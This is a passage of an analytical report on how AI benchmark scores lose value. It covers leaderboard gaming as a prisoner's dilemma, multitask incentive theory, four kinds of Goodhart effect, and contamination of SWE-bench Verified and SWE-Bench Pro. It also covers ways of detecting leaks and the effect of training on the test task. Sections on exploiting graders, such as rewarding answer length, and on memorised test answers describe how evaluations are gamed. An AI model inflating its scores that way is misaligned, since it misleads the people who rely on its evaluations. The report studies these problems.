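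Developers still have an incentive to game a ranking that its users distrust. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a set of interviews with eight computer scientists, found that all of them distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. They mostly chose models on colleagues' advice. Eight people are too few to generalise from, but their habits match those of the corporate buyers. If people use a ranking only to decide which five models to try, a developer in sixth place still has a strong reason to move up one place.

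The incentive to game a popular ranking extends well beyond the two or three strongest developers, because a company that cannot lead overall may still be able to announce that it is first among small models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers as competing for first place in many overlapping categories, such as models below a certain size or price, or those whose weights anyone can download.

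### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell a model that repairs 60% of fresh faults. Buyers who follow the RepairTest leaderboard will spend $100 million this year. If the two models tie on the leaderboard, the companies split the money equally. If one leads by ten points, its maker takes $80 million. Gaming costs a company $10 million in computing and engineers' time and adds ten points to its score. The table shows each company's income after that cost, in millions of dollars, with A's first.

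| | B stays honest | B games |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A games** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B stays honest, A earns $70 million by gaming and $50 million by staying honest. If B games, A earns $40 million by gaming and $20 million by staying honest. Gaming is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both do it. They end up tied, as they would have been if both had stayed honest, but each earns $10 million less. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

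Buyers lose as well. Both models now score 70% and repair 60% of fresh faults. Outsiders can't see how much each company gamed the benchmark, so they can no longer tell whether tied models are equally good.

Gaming pays here because it costs $10 million and shifts $30 million of sales. Suppose a company that games has a probability $p$ of being caught and then loses $L$ million in fines, cancelled contracts or reputation. Gaming stops paying when

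$$pL > 20 .$$

If the chance of exposure is 50%, a loss of just over $40 million is enough to deter gaming, but if the chance is 5%, the loss has to exceed $400 million. Phone reviewers could make exposure likely by running a benchmark app under a different name, and some manufacturers took the risk anyway.

Companies that compete repeatedly can also have a reason to stay honest. Suppose two companies each stay honest until the other is found gaming, then game every year after that. Breaking this truce earns a company an extra $20 million now and costs it $10 million in every later year. If it values next year's dollar at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, the truce holds when $\delta$ is at least two thirds. Most established companies value future money more than that. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and the truce gets harder to keep as more companies join the race.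 A company that only suspects its rivals of gaming will game too. Huawei's excuse in 2018 was that its rivals were already doing it.

Buyers who run their own tests weaken the incentive to game a ranking, since they don't choose by rank. If they account for a share $q$ of spending and divide it evenly between two equally good models, gaming shifts only $30(1-q)$ million. It becomes unprofitable when such buyers account for more than two thirds of spending. The surveyed companies were only partly independent of the public ranking, because they ran their own trials on a shortlist that was based partly on it.

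The table also assumes a fixed test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) adds a benchmark designer who chooses the testing procedure first, knowing that developers will then decide how much to spend on inflating their scores.

### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Gaming is often a matter of which work a company chooses to do, although the payoff table treats it as an addition to the company's normal work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this choice in employment, where an agent (say, a teacher) divides effort among several tasks and the principal (say, a school) can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters thought it would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity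 and creative thinking.

Suppose the school can measure how well pupils learn basic skills but not how well they learn to think. It pays the teacher $\alpha$ for each unit of measured results. Let $B_1$ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ the value of a little more effort on thinking. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills makes the teacher cut effort on thinking by some amount $k$, which depends on how the two tasks compete for time and energy. If the test has no random error, the best rate of pay is

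$$\alpha = B_1 - k B_2 .$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom write $k$ as $C_{12}/C_{22}$, where $C$ measures how burdensome the teacher finds the work. $C_{12}$ is the rate at which work on one task makes the other more burdensome, and $C_{22}$ is the rate at which teaching students to think becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it.

Suppose $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 1.5$. If the tasks don't compete, $k$ is 0 and the school should pay the full value of test results, which is 1. If each extra unit of drilling displaces half a unit of teaching children to think, $k$ is 0.5 and the best rate falls to 0.25. At $k = 0.8$ the best rate is −0.2, so the school would do better to discourage drilling than to reward it. When work on one task makes the other easier, $k$ is negative. At $k = -0.5$ the best rate is 1.75, so the school should reward test results at more than their own value.

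Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should sometimes offer no bonus at all. For example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder takes care over the details. If the job is worthless without that care, and the builder can shift attention freely between speed and detail, the best contract is a fixed fee, provided the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

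Buyers, journalists and investors together set the reward for a high rank, so none of them alone can lower it or replace it with a fixed fee. An AI developer with a limited number of engineers will move some of them from repairing large, old programs, which RepairTest leaves out, to fixing small Python faults, which it counts. This can happen without any cheating. The model may even get better at fixing small Python faults, but customers who need large, old programs repaired are worse off.

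### Four ways for a score to lose its value

Goodhart's law can operate through several mechanisms, and a remedy for one may not address another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In **regressional** Goodhart, choosing the highest score also tends to mean choosing a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of AI agents, illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height does help, but the tallest candidates' advantage in skill will usually be smaller than their height suggests. Luck causes the same problem on benchmarks, even if every developer is honest. If ten equally good models take RepairTest, one will probably come first, and its score will overstate its ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and calculates that halving the expected overstatement takes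 about four times as many tasks.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Bullet points and bold headings can make a complicated answer easier to read, so users have some reason to vote for answers that contain them. Heiner's example of where this can lead is a model that answers "What time is it?" with bold text, emoji, bullet points and a choice of options. In Heiner's account, human ratings of a model at first rise with its benchmark score, then level off, and can fall if the developer keeps pushing the score up.

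A score may also correlate with an ability only because something else affects both. A developer can then raise the score without improving the ability, which is one form of **causal** Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, uses answer length as a hypothetical example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a grader may learn to reward length. If it does, a developer can get higher grades by training a model to write longer answers that are no more informative.

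In the **adversarial** kind, somebody knows how others will use the measure and has different goals from theirs. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the benchmark results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta wanted a good result on each test, while buyers wanted to know how good a single model was.

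An adversary can deliberately exploit the other three mechanisms, for example by taking a noisy test repeatedly or by writing longer answers for a grader that scores them higher. Adding tasks to a benchmark can therefore reduce the effect of luck, but it does little to stop a developer who has studied the grader.

### How gaming changes the order

Uneven gaming can put two models in the wrong order, and the correlation between score and ability measures the damage across a whole leaderboard. Take the earlier equation $S = a + b$, where $a$ is the score a model would earn on fresh tasks and $b$ is its inflation. Let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of ability across the models on a leaderboard, which measures how widely they are spread, and let $\sigma_b$ be the same for gaming. If the two are independent, the correlation between score and ability is

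$$r = \frac{\sigma_a}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}} .$$

The table sets the spread of ability at ten points. The last column assumes that both quantities follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution.

| Spread of gaming, in points | Correlation of score with ability | Chance that the better of two models ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 65% |

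The top row applies both when no company games the benchmark and when all of them game it by the same amount, because inflating every score equally keeps $\sigma_b$ at zero and doesn't change the ranking.

It is convenient to assume that ability and gaming are independent, but this may well be wrong. Rich developers may have both better models and more staff to work on benchmarks. If ability and gaming each have a spread of ten points and are independent, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71. It rises to 0.87 if ability and gaming have a correlation of 0.5. If weaker developers game more because they are desperate to catch up, and the correlation is −0.5, it falls to 0.50.

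The distribution of the discrepancies matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same kind of sum, a goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, a higher measure still tends to mean more of the goal. But if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, a higher measure tends to mean less of the goal among the highest scores. A leaderboard on which a few developers had inflated their scores enormously could therefore be least reliable at the top, where most people look.

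The same amount of gaming also distorts a ranking more when the top models are closer together. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the Arena leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. If the boost from gaming keeps a spread of five points while the spread of ability falls from ten points to five, the correlation between score and ability drops from 0.89 to 0.71.

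### When the race does good

Despite these problems, competition on benchmarks has driven real progress. Even Singh and colleagues, who documented the private testing on Chatbot Arena, credit leaderboards with a pivotal role in advancing computer science. Hardt has proposed an explanation for why benchmarks worked for so long. Developers can use public scores to find where their models are weak, and small teams can use them to prove that they have built something good.

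In line with this view, Raman and colleagues found that a developer's new model tended to improve most in the categories where the developer had trailed the leader. Each extra ten points of deficit went with about 4.8 points of extra improvement, and the relationship was positive for ten of the twelve developers they could study. Developers also kept some of their own strengths. The number of companies within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and OpenRouter's users spread their requests over more developers.

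These results don't show how much of the improvement was real, because Raman and colleagues measured it in Arena scores. A developer could appear to catch up by learning to please voters instead of building a better model. The spread of usage is somewhat better evidence, since people who use a model for work find out whether it does the job, though rankings may have influenced which models they tried.

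In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, $k$ is negative when the work that raises a benchmark score also makes a model better at tasks outside the benchmark, and strong rewards are then beneficial. A broad test made of new, realistic faults might meet this condition, because a developer would have few ways to do well on it without building a model that repairs software.

Now suppose that such a test can't be gamed and that the same $10 million buys ten points of real improvement. Both companies still spend the money, end up tied and earn $40 million each, but their customers get models that repair 70% of fresh faults instead of 60%. Whether the race benefits anyone besides the companies therefore depends on whether real improvement or gaming is the cheaper way to gain ten points. Gaming is cheapest when the answers have already leaked into the training data.

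## Test answers that reach the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which tests software repair. OpenAI stopped endorsing its Verified version in February 2026.

### How the answers get in

Developers train language models to predict the next word in text collected largely from the web. If that text contains a test question and its answer, especially many times, the model can learn to reproduce the answer instead of working it out.

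Test questions reach the web in several ways. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for finding exact strings in web-sized collections of text, gives examples of four. Some benchmarks are drawn from the web, like SWE-bench and the questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other people turn a benchmark's questions into new benchmarks or online quizzes, as happened with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Papers and blog posts print questions as examples, as happened with GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Sometimes a question happens to match one on an existing web page. In most of the contaminated entries the search found, the question and the correct answer appeared together, exactly as in the benchmark.

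A search for exact text will mostly find exact copies, so that last result is weak evidence about subtler leaks. Developers' filters have the same weakness if they only delete documents that share a long run of words with a benchmark. Suppose a bug report in RepairTest, the invented benchmark, complains that an export function drops the last row of a table. Such a filter will catch a page that reproduces the report, but it will probably miss a Korean blog post that explains the fix or a forum thread that describes the same fault in other words, though either could teach a model the answer. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes some leakage as inevitable even after the company's filtering.

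Contamination is accidental when a developer filters for every benchmark it knows of but misses the Korean post. It is careless when a developer trains on everything on GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers share their code, without checking which benchmarks come from there. It is cheating when a developer deliberately trains its model on the test questions and their answers. Carelessness is tempting because a developer that doesn't look hard for leaks gets a higher score and can still truthfully deny training on the test on purpose. Filtering also removes useful training data. The fixes that answer SWE-bench's questions are part of the history of widely used programs, and a model that has never seen them will know less about those programs.

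### Looking for a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Usually only the developer can do this, so outsiders search public web collections and assume that the developer used something similar. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan studied two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Ganhotra reports that they found a gap of 32 to 62.5% between models' performance on the exercises most similar to training data and on those least similar. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since exercises that appear all over the web may also be easier.

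Testers who can't see the training data can compare a model's answer with the official one. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, includes such a check. On its test-writing tasks, successful answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.08 and 0.16 on two measures of similarity to the official solution, where an identical text would score 1. This makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it out differently. An independent answer can also look copied, because any correct fix shares some text with the official one, as *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) points out. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic has a Claude model estimate the probability that each answer came from memory, so the result depends on that model's judgement. The model gives weight to signs such as identical comments in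 the code and discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway.

A canary string is a long random code that benchmark creators put in their files. Developers can then delete every document containing the code from their training data. Testers can also ask a model to complete the code. Nobody could guess it, so a model that succeeds must have trained on a document that included it. The string protects only the copies that contain it. The Korean blog post would not contain it, and neither would the original GitHub pages behind SWE-bench, which predate the benchmark. Developers also have to choose to filter for it. And a model may have learned the string from a page that discusses canary strings, without having seen any test questions.

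Another method is to have the model complete a question from memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes showing a model the first 60% of a problem, then checking whether its continuation matches the rest and contains the right answer. A model that can answer a question after seeing only part of it was probably trained on it, unless the missing part was easy to guess. Failure is weaker evidence that the question was not in the training data, because the tester may have chosen the wrong prompt or the developer may have trained the model not to recite text. In either case, the model could still use what it learned when it takes the test.

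In *BenchChecker* (2026), Kong and colleagues heavily altered the code in a collection of old bugs and checked whether models still produced the original fix, which would suggest they had memorised it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes asking the same question in separate sessions, because a memorised answer should come out the same each time, though the answer to an easy question might too. Researchers can also measure how predictable the test's exact wording is to a model, but that requires probabilities that most companies don't give outsiders.

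Testers can also compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A sharp drop after that date suggests that the model memorized older answers. But the newer questions may just be harder, and some developers keep training a model on material from after the cutoff. *BenchChecker* notes that some cybersecurity benchmarks have shown only small drops, which could mean that few answers had leaked or that knowing them didn't help much. Newly written copies of an old test, such as GSM1k, control better for difficulty.

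### SWE-bench and the Verified subset

Researchers released SWE-bench in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. As in RepairTest, the model gets the code from before a fix, along with the issue, which is the bug report or request that led to the fix. The grader then runs the project's own tests. Some tests failed before the official fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and they check that the model hasn't broken something else. The model never sees the tests, and its code must pass all of them.

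Programmers wrote the first group of tests to check one particular fix, so other correct fixes may fail them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue is about the library ignoring a setting called "copy". To pass, a model must make the program display a warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the model can't read.

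OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge whether its models could act autonomously in ways that might be dangerous, so a benchmark that understated their ability was a safety problem. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem, and chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if reviewers removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

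This clean-up did not address contamination. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, which came from public GitHub pages. Some of the original SWE-bench tasks also contained the answer in the question, so a model could copy it without having seen the task in training. A 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, which *Cross-Context Verification* cites, found the solution in the issue's text or comments for 32.67% of successful repairs.

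### Why OpenAI dropped it

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI retired it on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for retiring it.

One problem was that many tasks were still broken. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found flaws in 59.4% that were serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details the issue never mentioned. For example, one task from the code checker Pylint failed every solution that lacked a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. A task from the mathematics library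 SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer might legitimately know that from Django's release notes, but the task used code from before the release, so the notes contained part of the answer.

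OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had fifteen turns to find prompts that drew out details. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, produced the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

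These transcripts are strong evidence that answers had leaked, but OpenAI published only a few examples and no count, so it is hard to tell how many. GPT-5's questions may also have contained hints, although OpenAI used a second model to check for them.

### How much the models remembered

In 2025, Liang and colleagues measured the problem more broadly by giving models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the issue text and the project's name, then asking which file needed fixing. The best model was right 76% of the time on Verified, but no model did better than 53% on tasks from other popular projects. This gap could partly reflect familiarity with Verified's twelve projects, and knowing a codebase like Django's is a real skill.

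A second experiment separates familiarity with the projects from memory of the answers. Liang and colleagues deleted functions from a file, asked models to rewrite them, and measured what share of five-token sequences matched the official fix (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9% matched on Verified and 18.2% on mostly newer tasks from the same projects. Familiarity should have helped about equally on both. In a third experiment, they showed eight models the code just before each faulty passage. The models reproduced at least one corrected passage exactly in 11.7 to 31.6% of tasks. Some corrections are only a line or two long, so a few of these matches may be guesses.

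A later study, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found a higher share of affected tasks. The researchers revealed each issue to the models a piece at a time, while human experts looked for details the models could not have read. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of Verified tasks, including cases where it only named the right file or function. On more than 18% of tasks, models recalled the patch itself or details of the tests, which is better evidence of a leaked answer.

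Chen and colleagues also disguised the code, much as the phone reviewers disguised their benchmark. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, rewrote some passages and reworded the issue, but kept the same bug. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%.

Most of the drop came from the new names, while rewording the issue by itself made little or no difference. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 before submitting the same fix, which suggests that the new names made the code harder to navigate rather than blocking recall of a memorised answer. The experiment therefore measures how much models depend on familiar code in general, not only on leaked answers.

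To check whether the disguise itself made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. But a drop of about a quarter, as on Verified, would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

### A ceiling near 84%

OpenAI's audit implies a limit on how high an honest score could go. Flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks make about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score

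$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\% .$$

The top score of 80.9% was less than three points, or about thirteen tasks, below this limit. The limit is approximate because some flawed tasks were very difficult but not impossible, and because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 could solve reliably.

Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and together they can hide differences in ability between models. Suppose Model A solves 376 of the 418 sound tasks and has memorized the answers to 28 flawed ones, while Model B solves 404 sound tasks and has memorized nothing. Both score 80.8%, though B is better at repairing software. The two problems also compound. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the official fix can pass, while a model that has to work out the fix will fail. As models run out of sound tasks to solve, further gains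 have to come from the flawed ones, where memorization helps most.

Scores kept rising. In figures collected by R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed at least 59 of the 82 flawed tasks. Memorization is an obvious explanation, but a stronger model may also be better at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Anthropic has argued that contamination does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement.

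### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes two protections against contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who builds on the code to share the result on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons. Another 276 tasks use private code bought from startups. Scale keeps 858 more tasks hidden so that it can later check whether models have been tuned to the public ones.

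The licence is only a deterrent, since the code is still on the public web. All six models with results on both sets did worse on the startups' code. That could be because the public code leaked into their training data, or because the startups' code is harder.

Scale also tried to avoid Verified's other problems. It excluded trivial repairs, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines. The official solutions to Scale's tasks average 107 lines across four files. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task, specifying the names and behaviours that the tests check. Without these lists, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

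In February, OpenAI reported that its contamination probes had found leaks to be much rarer on Pro than on Verified, and that no model had reproduced a complete official fix. Developers were soon more cautious in their footnotes to the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores. Anthropic wrote, in a footnote Ganhotra quotes, that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. Such notes warn readers that a score may be inflated, but readers can't correct for it unless the developer also publishes the score without the flagged tasks.

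The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The starting point makes that rise look larger than it was. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists 23.3% as GPT-5's score and the highest at the time, but the paper reports that figure for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results, which mention no spending limit, so a change in test conditions raised the same model's score by about sixteen points.

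OpenAI also audited Pro and published the results in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By that estimate, 70% of the tasks were sound, yet the top score was 80.3%. Some of the excess could have come from broken tasks whose tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, so it shouldn't all be attributed to memorization. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. The table shows the number of tasks under each count.

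| | Agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at minimum | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with tests that checked too little | 30 | 69 |
| Broken tasks passed for some other reason, at minimum | 26 | 36 |

The last row comes to between 3.6% and 4.9% of the benchmark. This is a minimum because it assumes that the model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests. If the model failed some of those, it must have passed more of the others. But even these passes may not all come from memory. The model may have guessed what a vague task required, and the reviewers may have wrongly called some tasks broken.

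### OpenAI's own place in the ranking

OpenAI was judging a test on which its own model trailed its rivals'. In the June figures from R&D World, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro, while two Anthropic models scored 80% or more. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July and reports that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that Thursday. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) says in its headline that Grok 4.5, a rival model, had just overtaken OpenAI's, and quotes users who accused the company of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose.

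The audit could be right despite OpenAI's motive. OpenAI had found the same kinds of flaw in SWE-bench in 2024, when it had no such ranking to escape, and Deng and colleagues acknowledged that correct solutions might fail their tests. But outsiders have to take the 30% on trust. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recompute every model's score on the sound tasks alone and see whether OpenAI's models moved up the ranking.

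## Training for the tested task and for the judges' taste

A developer can raise a benchmark score without using leaked answers. If the benchmark asks multiple-choice questions, the developer can train its model on thousands of others like them. If people vote on the answers, it can train the model to write the way voters like. A search for copied test questions will not detect either method, and the model may gain some real skill from the training.

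### The same practice for every model

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named the first method "training on the test task", which means training on material of the same kind as a benchmark's questions, without using the questions themselves. The researchers do not consider it malpractice. Some developers mix question-and-answer exercises into the web text a model learns from. Others try several mixtures of training text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, which can favour test-like text even if nobody deliberately adds any.

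One study tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as chatbots. It used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects from law to physics. It then compared models trained before and after November 2023, roughly when developers' technical reports began to mention training for the tested task.

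Newer models often use more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. The researchers fitted the equation

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N ,$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $r$ the accuracy of random guessing, $C$ the computing power used in training, and $c_e$ the point at which scores start to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

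The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice, and some jumped from the level of guessing, which suggests that the newer models had already had plenty of similar training.

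Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after heavy practice on the tested task, so the practice did not hide all the real differences between models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap between newer and older models by giving some older models the practice and leaving others alone. The practised models pulled ahead by slightly more than the newer models had, so practice alone can produce a gap of that size. Another round of practice for both groups removed the lead.

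Another experiment makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use a format called cloze, in which the model never sees the list of options and the grader checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no lead on either benchmark in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions with all four options listed, as in MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers ran it in the cloze format. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more about the subjects.

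The adjustment changed the ranking as well as the scores. Models moved an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, where one moved 21. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Afterwards, none of the three families did better than its computing power would predict. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

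Practice also made some sudden jumps in ability look less mysterious. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones suddenly do. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above guessing only at about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise above guessing at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly a seventeenth as many.

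The newer models are still worth using. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a model almost nine times its size, and smaller models are much cheaper to run. Someone who just needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions has little reason to care that an older model could have learned to do it, but this matters to researchers comparing training methods, because the raw scores reflect both the method and how much each model was trained on the task.

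Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training for the tested task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers doubt that anyone can detect or forbid training for the tested task, so they propose to give every model the same training before comparing them.

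### Do the rankings agree afterwards?

If unequal practice distorts rankings, equal practice should make rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training a separate copy of each model for each benchmark (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026).

They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so this share rose from about 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even tests of the same subject had ranked models differently before; for the two mathematics benchmarks, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

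After this training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. Much of what had looked like the models' individual strengths and weaknesses apparently reflected what each had been trained on earlier. The result may not hold for the strongest current models on long software tasks, because the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters and most of the tests were short and multiple-choice.

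The method also depends on finding suitable practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which the model practises on first to learn the format. The model then attempts the benchmark's other questions many times, and training rewards the answer it gives most often to each, without using the official answers. Because this method trains on the benchmark's own questions, Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored almost the same on both halves.

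They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and to versions that research groups had trained further to improve their reasoning. In the published results, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had received the same practice, the gap almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, kept its lead. It had been trained on the output of a much stronger model, which may have taught it something that the practice could not.

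These results don't show whether practice reveals an ability the base model already had or teaches it a new one. Either way, a published 27-point gain is poor evidence for a new training method if a little practice on the same task improves the base model by about as much.

A good model can also score poorly because it is unfamiliar with the task. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first but reached accuracy comparable to doctors' after training for the task. A low score on a new benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model could do with some training.

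### Buying practice questions

Developers now buy practice material on a large scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This requires tasks that a program can grade, and most benchmarks consist of them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that teams at AI companies therefore inevitably build training tasks close to the benchmarks, and that "training on the test set is a new art form".

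For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about the market for training tasks. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence. Many coding tasks have followed the format of SWE-bench Verified, and the company Prime Intellect has offered outsiders bounties for building tasks based on prominent benchmarks. But suppliers also said demand was growing for tasks based on ordinary office work, such as filing expense reports, and for coding tasks closer to a programmer's real job.

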